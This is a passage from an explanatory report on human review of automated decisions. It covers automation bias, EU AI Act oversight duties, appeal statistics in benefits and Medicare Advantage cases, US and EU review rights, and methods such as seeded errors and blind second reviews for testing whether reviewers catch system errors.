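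### What reviewers learn about results

A reviewer who never learns how her cases turned out can't tell whether she overrides the system too often or too rarely. The agency can send her the results of appeals and later investigations, but this feedback is incomplete because many people never appeal. It should include cases where she accepted the system's output, or she will learn only about her overrides.

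Airport security uses a quicker method. The EDPS describes software that inserts images of fictional threats into the X-rays screeners are checking, at unpredictable intervals, and immediately tells them whether they found the threat. Real threats are rare, so the inserted images keep screeners alert and give them practice. A benefits agency could similarly give its reviewers old cases whose right answers it knows, mixed in with new ones.

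Training can start before anyone reviews a live case. The EDPS recommends showing reviewers examples of the system's failures and how to respond, and cites research in which direct experience of failures reduced automation bias. Vicente and Matute mention, however, that people who see an AI fail at the start may become too reluctant to use it. Trainees should probably also see the system succeed, in realistic proportion to its failures.

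Reviewers also learn from the system, including its mistakes. After participants had classified 60 samples with AI advice, Vicente and Matute switched the AI off and had them classify more samples alone. In the third experiment, participants who had used the AI without a warning misclassified 24% of the type of sample the AI had always got wrong, compared with 6% for people who had never used it. Participants who had been warned misclassified 15%, which was not significantly different from either group.

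This is a better argument for warnings than their effect on live decisions. It also complicates two of the other remedies, because a reviewer who has worked with a system for a year may repeat its errors even when she judges a case before seeing its answer, and so may a second reader who can't see the answer at all. An agency could rotate some staff through work without the system to keep their judgement more independent.

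### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The EU AI Act makes some of these design choices legal duties for high-risk systems. Article 14 deals with how the provider, the company that develops the system, prepares it for oversight. People must be able to oversee it effectively while it is in use, with suitable interface tools. The provider must build oversight measures into the system where this is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these measures must enable reviewers to:

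- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system safely

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions for using the system, so a provider can affect how an agency organises its work, for example by stating that a review needs the original documents. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a minimum time per case or a share of errors that reviewers must catch. Article 14 requires two people to confirm a result only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical characteristics, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

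The law that postponed these duties until December 2027 for listed uses came into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes. The digital rights network EDRi objected in *AI Omnibus deal* that organisations could use harmful systems for longer without safeguards such as human oversight.

Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that the Act's duty concerning automation bias will achieve much. They argue that the duty falls on providers, although much of the problem comes from the design and setting of the work, which the deployer largely controls. They also ask how anyone would enforce a requirement of awareness, and whether the Act should regulate the risk of automation bias directly. They propose that the technical standards supporting the Act refer to current research on how people use AI.

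In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people who knew that the AI made mistakes still followed many of them, which supports the critics. A provider could satisfy the Act's wording about awareness with an on-screen warning that barely changes how many errors reviewers catch. But awareness is only one item on the list, and Article 14 also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively". A regulator could reasonably find that a system fails this broader requirement if it shows reviewers a warning but gives them no access to the underlying evidence.

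The EDPS is more specific about what effective oversight takes, though its briefing is not an interpretation of the law. It adopts four conditions from earlier research: the reviewer must have a way to intervene, the relevant information, real freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role. It holds organisations, as well as reviewers, responsible for creating these conditions. It says an organisation whose staff rely heavily on recommendations should presume the system is automated and supervise it accordingly.

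The EDPS also recommends regular external audits of how reviewers behave, including how often they agree with the system and whether they should make their own judgment before seeing its output. It cites an audit that found Spanish police followed 95% of the recommendations from VioGén, a system they use to assess the risk of domestic violence. That figure is a reason to investigate, but agreement alone doesn't show that the officers were deferring to the system.

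## Human review after an automated decision

If nobody checks a decision before it takes effect, or the reviewer misses an error, the affected person may still be able to request a review, but by then the harm has begun. A claimant whose benefit is stopped has to pay her rent without it while she waits. People also have to request these reviews themselves, so reviewers see only the decisions that people contest.

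People contest only the decisions that go against them, so post-decision review can correct wrongful denials of benefits but not wrongful approvals.

### 10,000 denials and 120 corrections

In a hypothetical example, an agency's software denies 10,000 claims in a year, and 1,500 of the denials are wrong. One in ten of the wrongly denied people appeals, and 80% of those who appeal win. The 150 appeals therefore correct 120 errors, which is 8% of the wrongful denials. The other 1,380 errors remain uncorrected, 1,350 because the person never appealed and 30 because the appeal failed.

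The agency might report that it reversed 80% of the denials people appealed, and a journalist might conclude that the software is wrong 80% of the time. But the reversal rate depends heavily on who appeals. Suppose that some of the 8,500 rightly denied people appeal too, and that they all lose:

| Share of rightly denied people who appeal | Appeals | Denials reversed | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
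| 0% | 150 | 120 | 80% |
| 2% | 320 | 120 | 37.5% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 120 | 12% |

In every row, 15% of the denials are wrong. A much worse system could also produce the reversal rate in the first row. If 6,000 of the 10,000 denials were wrong and only wrongly denied people appealed, at the same rate and with the same success, there would be 600 appeals and 480 reversals, which is also a reversal rate of 80%.

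Denials can be wrong even when few people appeal them. Michigan's unemployment agency reviewed fraud cases in which no one had appealed, and it reversed 85% of the findings its computer had made alone.

Appeals are still a fairly efficient way to find errors. In the second row, if each appeal takes an hour, the agency spends 320 hours to correct 120 errors, or 2.7 hours per error. A reviewer who read all 10,000 denials beforehand at 12 minutes each, with a catch rate of 40%, would correct 600 errors in 2,000 hours, or 3.3 hours per error. People who were wrongly denied are more likely to appeal, and they may bring evidence that was not in the file. But appeals reveal only a small share of the errors.

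To correct more errors, the agency should first look at how many people appeal. If every wrongly denied person who appealed won, the agency would correct 150 errors instead of 120. If twice as many wrongly denied people appealed and 80% still won, it would correct 240.

### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

US health insurance has similar figures on a much larger scale. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide Medicare, the public health coverage mainly for people aged 65 and over. They often require prior authorisation, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay.

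According to KFF, a health policy research organisation, Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorisation requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those. Insurers therefore fully or partly overturned about 9.3% of all denials on appeal, or roughly 380,000.

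If appeals always reached the right result, at least 9.3% of the denials were wrong. The true share could be far higher, because 88.5% of the denials were never appealed. Some overturned denials may have been correct on the evidence the insurer had at the time, for example if a doctor left out a test result and sent it with the appeal. KFF's figures include denials by people as well as by software, so they do not measure the accuracy of any algorithm.

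### The lawsuit over UnitedHealth's nH Predict

nH Predict is software from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. It estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing home, by comparing the patient with earlier ones. Accounts of the software often cite a 90% error rate.

In November 2023, the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*). They alleged that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement to cut off care that Medicare Advantage patients needed. Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth stopped paying for his therapy after 19 days, his appeal failed, and his family spent about $150,000 on care in the year before he died.

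The 90% figure that the complaint presented as an error rate is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The complaint also alleged that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures are true, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Those reversals would be very weak evidence about the 99,800 denials that policyholders did not appeal.

UnitedHealth replied that it does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It described the tool as a guide for families and care providers about what help a patient may need, and said that it bases coverage on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. The dispute is therefore about how staff used the predictions. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. If so, staff had little freedom to depart from the prediction, even though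 the company described the tool as a guide.

A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. This is better evidence of a change in the company's process than the 90% figure, but it does not show that nH Predict caused the increase or that the additional denials were wrong.

In February 2025, the court dismissed most of the claims but allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue, because the plan documents said that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. It also excused the plaintiffs from first completing every stage of Medicare's appeal process. The court did not decide whether the allegations were true, and the case moved to the exchange of evidence.

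### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per denial

At Cigna, another large insurer, doctors did sign the denials. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported in March 2023 that a system called PxDx checked claims against a list of the tests and procedures Cigna would cover for each diagnosis. If a claim did not match the list, the system passed it to a doctor, who could sign a batch of denials without opening the patients' files. ProPublica calculated from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

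If ProPublica's account is right, the review was nominal, because a doctor cannot open a file in 1.2 seconds, much less judge whether an unusual test was justified. ProPublica also cited a document in which the company expected only 5% of people to appeal. If wrongly denied people appealed at that rate, 95% of the wrongful denials would stand even if every one of their appeals succeeded.

Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple tool for matching codes, not artificial intelligence, and that it sped up payment for common, fairly cheap tests. It also said that no patient went without care because of PxDx, since doctors reviewed claims after treatment. That timing does distinguish PxDx from nH Predict, although a patient whose claim is denied may still have to pay the bill.

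Cigna acknowledges that it used PxDx and that the system matched codes. The timings come from ProPublica's reporting and are not court findings. In March 2025, a federal judge in California let part of a lawsuit over PxDx proceed but did not decide whether the patients' claims were wrongly denied.

### State laws that require a clinician

Several states have responded by letting only clinicians deny care. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. A 2025 Texas law forbids the companies that review treatment requests from using an automated system to make such a denial, even in part.

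The Cigna denials that ProPublica described had a doctor's signature, so a law that required only a signature would not have stopped them. A more useful law took effect in Arizona in July 2026. It requires a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgement, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. But an insurer could still let its directors click through the denials quickly.

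Many patients are also outside the scope of state laws, because federal law largely exempts Medicare Advantage plans, and employer plans that pay claims from the employer's own funds, from state insurance rules. Medicare separately requires a health professional with relevant expertise to review a denial on medical grounds.

### Rights to human review in the EU, the UK and California

Outside particular industries, the right to human review usually comes from privacy or consumer law. When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent to make a solely automated decision, Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives the person the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision instead, that law has to provide the safeguards. The organisation normally has one month to respond to a request, and can take two more if the case is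 complex.

The UK's Article 22C contains similar rights and also requires the organisation to tell people about the automated decisions it has taken about them. Neither article expressly requires the organisation to suspend a decision while reviewing it.

California requires businesses to offer either a way to opt out of automated decision-making or an appeal to a person with authority to overturn the decision. An opt-out takes effect before any harm, but few people have a reason to use it because they don't yet know whether the software would refuse them. An appeal reaches fewer people, but they know they have something to gain.

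Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for tools that a business uses solely to assess someone's ability to perform in hiring or admission decisions, provided the tools work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate. The company that rejected 950 job applicants without reading their applications might therefore not have to offer them an opt-out or an appeal. California does let people find out how the technology used their information and what output it produced.

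### Colorado's "meaningful human review"

Colorado's law sets much more detailed requirements for the reviewer. She must be trained and have authority to approve, modify or override the decision. She must consider the relevant primary evidence available and not "default to the system output". The company must give her enough information to understand the output's purpose, its main limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the principal factors that produced it.

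The rules that the attorney general adopted in November 2026 set deadlines, which Staney lists for employers:

- The employer tells a rejected candidate what part the tool played within 30 days.
- If she asks for more information, it answers within 15 days.
- If she asks for human review, it confirms the request within 10 days and finishes the review within 45.

A candidate who asks for review on the day she receives the notice could therefore wait 75 days from the original decision, by which time somebody else will probably have the job.

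The adopted rules also say that AI "may not assist" in the review. This should stop a company from answering an appeal by having a second model check the first one's decision. Whether the ban goes further depends on which tools it covers. The August 2026 draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* applied it to "ADMT", the statute's term for automated decision-making technology. If the final rule uses the term in the same way, a reviewer might still be allowed to work from a machine-written summary that omits a document she needs, because the statute excludes some tools that only summarise information.

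A company must provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". In the August draft, which the department later revised, the factors included how serious and reversible the harm was, what the review would cost, and the company's size. Under that draft, a review was presumed reasonable when the harm was a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, such as housing, unless the company proved otherwise. Some limit makes sense, since reviewers who spend an hour on a refused store card can't spend it on an eviction. But the burden of proof matters a great deal, because a company that has automated its decisions to save money can easily say that it has no qualified reviewers.

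The draft's example of a store card shows how little a review might involve. A shopper applies at the till, and the software refuses her because her credit score is below the store's threshold. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly and confirms the refusal, without having to look at any underlying evidence.

The loan applicant whose credit file contained someone else's debt would lose in a review like that, because the software worked properly when it gave her a score of 14% based on data that included the debt. She would have to use Colorado's separate right to correct inaccurate data. Under the draft, she could have the bank decide again once it had removed the debt, and her new score of 4% would get her the loan. The statute does not let people correct predictions or scores, so an applicant who has an accurate file but thinks 14% is too high would still depend on the human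 review.

The draft also called for a reviewer who had not made the original decision and did not report to the person who had, where feasible. SIFMA (2026), which represents the US securities industry, argued that reviewers should be judged on competence and authority instead of organisational separation. A small firm may have only one person who understands the decision. But a reviewer who has to overrule her own manager has little authority in practice, like the Polish employment advisers whose managers discouraged overrides.

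### Reasons specific enough to challenge

A person can't contest a mistake that she can't detect from the notice. Under the August draft, a company could not cite only its "internal standards or policies" when it refused someone, but it could give her credit score and length of employment as the reasons.

A notice that names only the category of information used may still be too vague. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that master's student Kerry Thornhill filed on a later draft, gives the example of a job applicant whose record shows four months of relevant experience when the employer requires twelve. If the notice mentions only "employment information", she won't know what to check. If it gives both numbers, she can point out that the record omits a job, or argue that the employer should have counted other work as relevant.

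Thornhill also separates the factors behind a system's output from the organisation's reasons for acting on it. In the loan example, the debt raised the score to 14%, and the bank refused the loan because its threshold was 10%. The applicant can dispute the debt with a copy of her identity card, but she would have to argue that the bank should make an exception for her to dispute the threshold.

### Filing without a fight

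The August draft set sensible requirements for filing a request. The notice had to link directly to the request form, and the form had to be available at any hour, involve few steps, and let the person explain what was wrong and add evidence. The company could not make the person open a new account.

It also helped people who had no documents. If the company had obtained the data from somebody else and had nothing to support it, the person only had to say it was wrong. Under Robodebt, people had to find old payslips to disprove a figure that the government had calculated.

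Easier filing brings in weaker appeals as well as good ones. Suppose that a simpler form raises the share of wrongly denied people who appeal from 10% to 20%, and the share of rightly denied people who appeal from 2% to 6%. The agency would then get 810 appeals instead of 320 and correct 240 errors instead of 120. At an hour per appeal, each correction would take about 3.4 hours instead of 2.7. The extra time is modest given that twice as many people are helped, but the agency has to employ enough reviewers for 810 appeals, or the delays will get worse.

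### Suspending the harm

An agency can prevent much of the harm from a wrong decision by not applying it until the review is over. The August draft required this "where possible". SIFMA objected that the requirement went beyond the powers the law gave the department, so a company should check the adopted rules on this point.

Suppose the 10,000 denials each stop an existing benefit of €800 a month, and a review takes 45 days. Unless the agency keeps paying during the review, each person who appeals goes without €1,200. If it keeps paying all 320 people who appeal, it spares the 150 who were wrongly denied a combined loss of €180,000. It also pays €204,000 to the 170 who were not entitled to it, and may have to ask for that money back. Preventing the wrongful loss surely matters more for someone who needs the benefit to eat, although a later demand for €1,200 can also do harm. People who know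 they will lose may also appeal to keep the payments going.

Suspending a decision until a human reviews it works less well when the person never had what she was refused. A bank can suspend a loan refusal only by lending the money, and an employer can't keep a job open for every rejected applicant. In these cases, a faster review is the best substitute.

### Correcting everyone with the same fault

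Because software repeats its mistakes, one successful appeal can lead an organisation to everybody else whom the same faulty rule affected.

Suppose 900 of the agency's 1,500 wrongful denials come from one rule that misreads irregular pay. At the usual rates, 90 of these people appeal and 72 win. If the reviewers handle each appeal separately, the other 828 people remain wrongly denied. If someone notices that these 72 denials have the same cause, the agency can fix the rule, run all 10,000 claims again and correct all 900. Adding the 48 successful appeals among the other 600 people brings the total to 948 corrections, or 63% of the wrongful denials instead of 8%.

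The agency can find other people harmed by the same fault only if reviewers record why each decision was wrong and someone with the power to reopen closed cases compares those records. It should also repay people without waiting for them to apply, since most of them did not appeal the first time. None of the rights to human review described above expressly requires a search for other victims, because each right belongs to the person who asks. An organisation therefore needs its own rule, for example that three successful appeals with the same cause lead to a search of every decision since the fault began.

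## Testing whether the review works

The easiest thing to measure about a review is how often the reviewer overrides the system. Suppose reviewers at a benefits agency override 2% of the software's decisions. That may be right if the software is wrong 2% of the time, but if it is wrong 10% of the time, 1,000 decisions contain 100 errors and reviewers override only 20, so at least 80 errors get through.

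Even when the override rate matches the system's error rate, the reviewers may be changing the wrong cases. If the system had a 2% error rate and reviewers picked 20 of the 1,000 cases to override at random, the rates would match, but at that pace the reviewers would correct only about one of the 50 errors in every 2,500 cases.

High override rates are just as hard to interpret. Prescribing software alerts doctors to problems with allergies, doses and drug interactions, and doctors often override the alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of these alerts. Override rates ranged from 46% to 96%, and the share of overrides that experts judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. In one study, doctors overrode 78% of alerts about doses for patients with kidney problems, and experts judged only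 29% of those overrides appropriate. In another, doctors overrode 69% of allergy alerts for outpatients, and experts judged all of those overrides appropriate.

A 90% override rate can be reasonable if most of the alerts are useless. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant, although the researchers had chosen drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode.

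The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, recommends using the override rate only as a starting point for investigation. That seems right. If one reviewer never overrides the system while her colleagues override it in 6% of similar cases, her manager should find out why.

A very short review time can prove that no review happened, as with the 1.2 seconds per denial that ProPublica calculated at Cigna. A longer time doesn't prove that the officer reviewed the file, because it may have stayed open while they answered the phone.

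Reviewers' own reports can reveal obstacles that logs don't record. The Dutch Data Protection Authority describes a handbook for Polish employment advisers which stated that the system recorded every change they made. A trainer also warned them that the ministry would check corrections and ask them to justify any they made. Advisers could mention these warnings in an interview, whereas the log would show only that overrides were rare. But reviewers are less reliable about their own judgement, because people can know that an AI makes mistakes and still follow its wrong advice, as in Vicente and Matute's experiments.

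### Whether the advice changed the reviewer's mind

A reviewer can agree with a machine without being influenced by it, so to tell whether the advice changed her answer, an organisation needs her answers from both before and after she saw it.

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, applied this idea to four medical studies with more than 15,000 decisions. They report 330 clinicians, although the figures for the separate studies add up to 314. The clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's advice and then made a final diagnosis.

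The influence index is a clinician's agreement with the AI after seeing its advice minus her agreement before, with both figures adjusted for chance. Suppose a clinician answers 100 yes-or-no questions and would match the AI on 50 of them by chance. Her first answers match the AI's on 70 questions, which is 20 of the 50 possible matches beyond chance, or 0.4. Her final answers match on 80, which is 30 of the 50, or 0.6, so the index is 0.2.

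Two of the studies had almost the same level of agreement for very different reasons:

| | Knee MRI | Spine X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis agreed with the AI | 71% | 72% |
| Clinician changed the diagnosis | 6% | 24% |
| Influence index | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Odds of an error without the AI, divided by the odds with it | 1.06 | 2.00 |

The radiologists reading the MRI scans mostly agreed with the AI because they had reached the same diagnosis themselves. The orthopaedists reading the X-rays changed their minds much more often and halved their odds of an error. Only seven orthopaedists took part, each reading 12 images, so the exact figures for X-rays are uncertain. The MRI index of zero may also be slightly too low, since every subgroup of those radiologists had an index between 0.03 and 0.18.

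The index rises whether people follow right or wrong advice, so Campagner and colleagues add two measures of mistakes. The first compares the odds that a clinician gave up a right answer for wrong advice with the odds that she kept it. The second compares the odds that she kept a wrong answer despite right advice with the odds that she switched. A value well above 1 on either measure is a bad sign. The MRI radiologists scored 0.02 on the first and 6.94 on the second, so they hardly ever gave up a right answer for wrong advice, but they usually rejected advice that would have helped.

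A fourth measure, "appropriate influence", is meant to show whether people relied on the AI better than they would have by chance. It ranged from −0.59 to 0.04 across the studies, but these low scores don't necessarily show poor reliance. When the clinician and the AI were both right from the start, the measure counts the case as appropriate only if the clinician then became more confident, which lowers the score of an expert who was already certain.

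The influence index is probably the most practical of these measures for an agency, because it doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. If reviewers record a judgement before seeing the software's output, the agency can calculate the index on live cases every month. A high index means that reviewers tend to change their judgements to match the output. Whether they should depends on whether the reviewer or the software is right, and the agency needs one of the tests below to find that out.

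### Logs of time and evidence

The weakest useful test is to log what the reviewer opened before the decision took effect and how long she spent, then compare that time with the shortest time a careful review takes.

Suppose reviewers confirmed 1,000 denials last month. They opened at least one original document in 640 of these cases, and in 580 of those they also spent at least four minutes, the shortest credible time for a review. At most 58% of the denials therefore had a meaningful review. The true figure may be much lower, since a reviewer can open a payslip without reading it.

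In *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, the ICO asks organisations to log each override and the reason for it. A log of overrides alone would leave out the denials that reviewers accepted without examining them, so the agency should record every case.

Logging can change how reviewers behave, even though it doesn't alter anyone's case. The Dutch Data Protection Authority warns that monitoring may discourage reviewers from challenging an algorithm. They may also start opening documents just so the log shows they did. An agency can reduce both problems by explaining what it records and by checking accepted outputs as closely as overrides.

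### A blind second review

A second review can show whether the first reviewer's decisions were right:

1. Draw a random sample of cases, including those where the reviewer accepted the output.
2. Hide the system's output and the first reviewer's decision.
3. Have an experienced caseworker decide each case from the full evidence.
4. Give the cases on which she and the first reviewer or the system disagree to a third person, who also sees neither answer.
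5. Compare the settled answer with the system's output and the first reviewer's decision.

A sample of cases with known correct answers can be used to estimate the system's error rate, the catch rate (the share of its errors that reviewers correct) and the wrong-reversal rate (the share of its right outputs that they reverse). Suppose the system was wrong in 20 of 400 sampled cases, and reviewers corrected eight of those errors but also reversed four of the 380 right outputs. The wrong-reversal rate is about 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4% to 2.7%. The catch rate is 40%, but its interval runs from 22% to 61% because the sample contained only 20 errors.

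A test of human review is weaker if it leaves out the cases where reviewers accepted the system's output, or if it samples unrepresentative reviewers. For example, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* re-examined 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts and found that 68% were appropriate. It included no accepted alerts and sampled only the prescribers with the highest override rates, so it can't show how well prescribers in general responded to alerts.

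In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, the reviewers of 300 overrides did not know how often each prescriber overrode alerts, so those rates could not influence them. Their agreement was 0.93, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But they knew that the prescriber had overridden the alert in every case.

High agreement between expert reviewers doesn't prove that they are right. If two reviewers rely on the same database entry with the wrong date of birth, both may approve the same wrongful refusal. For part of the sample, the second reviewer should check the facts with a source outside the file, such as the claimant or her employer.

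The people in this sample are real, so the agency must correct any error it finds. It should do the second review before the decision takes effect if it can, and otherwise reopen the case straight away.

### Seeded errors

An agency can measure how often reviewers catch errors by adding seeded errors, which are cases with known wrong outputs, to the review queue. Airport security does the same when it inserts fictional threats into scans. Seeding helps because a random sample of cases contains few errors. The Dutch Data Protection Authority suggests regular "mystery-shopping" of this kind, and the ICO lists it as an option.

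In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal queue of 14 radiologists at a breast-screening service over nine months. All the radiologists had consented to the study, but none reported recognising an inserted case. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session.

| Setting | Share of cases with cancer | Cancers missed | False alarms |
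|---|---|---|---|
| Normal work | About 1% | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory | 50% | 12% | 27% |

The difference in false alarms was not statistically significant, but the difference in missed cancers was. Each of the 15 cancers missed in normal work was found by at least one of the six radiologists, and seven were found by all six.

The comparison isn't perfect because the radiologists knew that the laboratory cases weren't current patients, and because they were looking for cancers rather than checking a machine's recommendations. Still, Evans and colleagues point out that people should try harder with apparently real patients, so low motivation is unlikely to explain why the radiologists missed more cancers at work. They were probably readier to call a doubtful image normal there because cancer was rare. A hospital that tested them only in the laboratory would have concluded that they found 88%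 of cancers, when they found 70% at work.

An agency can adapt the method in five steps:

1. Take past cases whose right answers it has confirmed.
2. Replace names and other identifying details, and attach a wrong output.
3. Add them to the normal queue slowly and without a recognisable pattern.
4. Count how many the reviewers correct.
5. Tell the reviewers afterwards which cases they missed.

The software must prevent a seeded case from producing a letter, payment or official record that could affect a real person. Evans and colleagues used fictitious names and numbers, and blocked any official interpretation of the cases. A radiologist learned that a case was a test only when she tried to enter a final abnormal report. A benefits agency would also need to stop a reviewer from calling a real employer, perhaps by having the test team answer her queries. Testers should not put a wrong output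 on a live claim, because the reviewer may miss it.

Reviewing seeds also takes time away from real claimants. At 12 minutes each, 250 seeds a year take up 50 hours of review time, which is little for an agency that handles 300 reviews a day.

Seeded errors measure how well a review works, but they may not improve it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes two laboratory experiments that compared double reading with a screening method that used inserted test cases. Chen and Howe found no convincing evidence that the test cases made people better at telling tumours from healthy tissue.

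### How many seeded errors to use

If reviewers catch 40 of 50 seeded errors, their measured catch rate is 80%. Another 50 seeds would probably give a slightly different figure, so the agency needs an interval. The Wilson interval works well for shares, including those close to 0% or 100%. For a share p of n seeds, its ends are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With p = 0.8 and n = 50, the interval is (0.838 ± 0.117) ÷ 1.077, or about 67% to 89%, so the reviewers might be missing anywhere from one error in nine to one in three.

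| Seeds | Caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 250 | 200 | 75% to 84% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 77% to 82% |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many seeds. The formula also treats every seed as independent, so if ten reviewers each see five seeds and two of them catch almost nothing, the real uncertainty about the team is larger than the table shows. Five seeds are too few to judge an individual reviewer, and even fifty would give only a rough estimate.

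Using more seeded errors won't help if they are unlike the system's real errors. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of errors where the software misread a document, but only 20% where a record was false. If half the seeds are of each kind, the measured catch rate is 55%. If 90% of the real errors come from false records and the rest from misread documents, the true rate is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 20% = 27%. The blind second review is the best source of realistic seeds. Successful appeals are also useful, but they include only errors that people noticed and contested.

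The frequency of seeded errors matters because the screening study suggests that people search differently when errors are common. Adding one seeded error a day to a queue of 300 cases barely changes the error rate if the queue already contains 30 errors, but doubles it if the queue contains only one. Evans and colleagues raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to 1%, which they considered unlikely to affect the radiologists' behaviour.

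Seeded test cases are a poor way to measure wrong reversals, which are usually rare. If reviewers see 50 test cases with correct outputs and reverse none, the Wilson interval for the wrong-reversal rate still extends to 7%. An agency can get a better measure by having a second reviewer decide all of its real overrides again, since there are few enough to check. These should be mixed with accepted cases, and the second reviewer shouldn't be told which cases were overridden.

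### Withholding the score at random

The strongest test of whether a score improves decisions is to hide it from reviewers in some cases, chosen at random. The software still calculates and stores the score. The agency then compares outcomes in cases with and without a visible score. Because the cases were assigned at random, differences between applicants can't systematically explain the result. The trial of the Public Safety Assessment, the pretrial risk tool, worked this way.

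This comparison estimates the effect of showing the score, not how often the reviewer catches errors. The agency can make a second comparison without giving anyone an unchecked automated decision, because the stored scores show what the software would have decided alone in each case. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) report in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that Ben-Michael and colleagues developed a method for comparing a person with AI, a person alone and AI alone, and applied it to that trial.

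Hiding a score could harm someone if the score is already known to help, so an agency should run the trial only where it is unclear whether the score helps. It should exclude urgent cases and set a rule for stopping early if one group does clearly worse. The Dutch Data Protection Authority suggests a milder version, in which reviewers occasionally decide a case entirely without the algorithm.

### People whose outcomes nobody sees

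A trial needs outcomes, but a bank can't observe whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid. Hiding scores in one group doesn't solve this, because officers refuse applicants in both groups. Seeded errors and second reviews avoid the problem only by comparing decisions with a known or agreed answer instead of with what would have happened.

Reviewing refusals leaves some evidence of whether the review works. If a loan officer overrides a refusal and grants the loan, the bank finds out whether she was right by seeing whether the borrower repays. It can't check her decision to overturn an approval this way, because no loan is made.

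**Random assignment to reviewers.** If applications reach officers by chance, an organisation can learn from the lenient ones. Suppose three officers each receive 1,000 similar applicants:

| Officer | Approved | Defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 700 | 28 |
| Moderate | 800 | 44 |
| Lenient | 900 | 68 |

The moderate officer approved 100 more people than the strict one and had 16 more defaults, so about 16% of those additional applicants defaulted. For the further 100 the lenient officer approved, the figure was 24%. If the trend continued, 32% of the 100 applicants whom even the lenient officer refused would default. Angelova and colleagues used this kind of comparison to study bail judges.

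Besides random assignment, the reasoning requires each officer to approve everyone a stricter colleague would. Otherwise, the additional 100 aren't a distinct group. Officers must also affect repayment only through the decision to lend, not by giving some customers better terms or advice. The 32% also depends on the trend continuing among people nobody approved.

**Limited random approval.** A bank can lend to a small random sample of people it would otherwise refuse. If 30 of 200 such customers default, the default rate is 15%, with an interval of about 11% to 21%. Using the earlier figures of €600 gained per good loan and €5,400 lost per bad one, the bank earns €102,000 and loses €162,000, so the information costs €60,000. The bank learns that refusing such applicants saves money on average, although 85% of the sample repaid.

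This experiment needs few assumptions, but the sample must be random, the loans must be on normal terms, and the lending market must not change much before the bank uses the results. A default can also hurt the borrower, so the bank might limit the experiment to small loans or to applicants near the threshold. A court could hardly release a random sample of the defendants it considers most dangerous.

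An organisation can work out the best and worst possible effects of its review without guessing whether the people it refused would have repaid. Suppose loan officers turn 30 refusals into approvals, and 24 of those customers repay. That corrects 24 errors and adds six, a net reduction of 18. The officers also turn 20 approvals into refusals, which corrects 20 more errors if all 20 customers would have defaulted, or adds 20 if all would have repaid. The overall effect of the review is therefore somewhere between removing 38 errors and adding two.

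That range is useful because only 20 outcomes are missing. If officers had refused 500 people whom the software would have approved, the range would be too wide to be useful. The bank could narrow it by assuming that the people its officers refused were at least as risky as the ones they approved. But the bail study casts doubt on that assumption, because its central estimate implied that the defendants judges detained were lower-risk than the ones they released.

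### How reviewers change with practice

A two-week trial may not predict how people will review in their second year. They may come to trust the system too much, tire of its alerts or learn when it is wrong. In a July 2026 paper, Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour.

They recommend measuring four effects. Suppose an agency compares the share of right decisions among groups of reviewers after six months:

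| Reviewer's experience | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Never saw the score | 80% |
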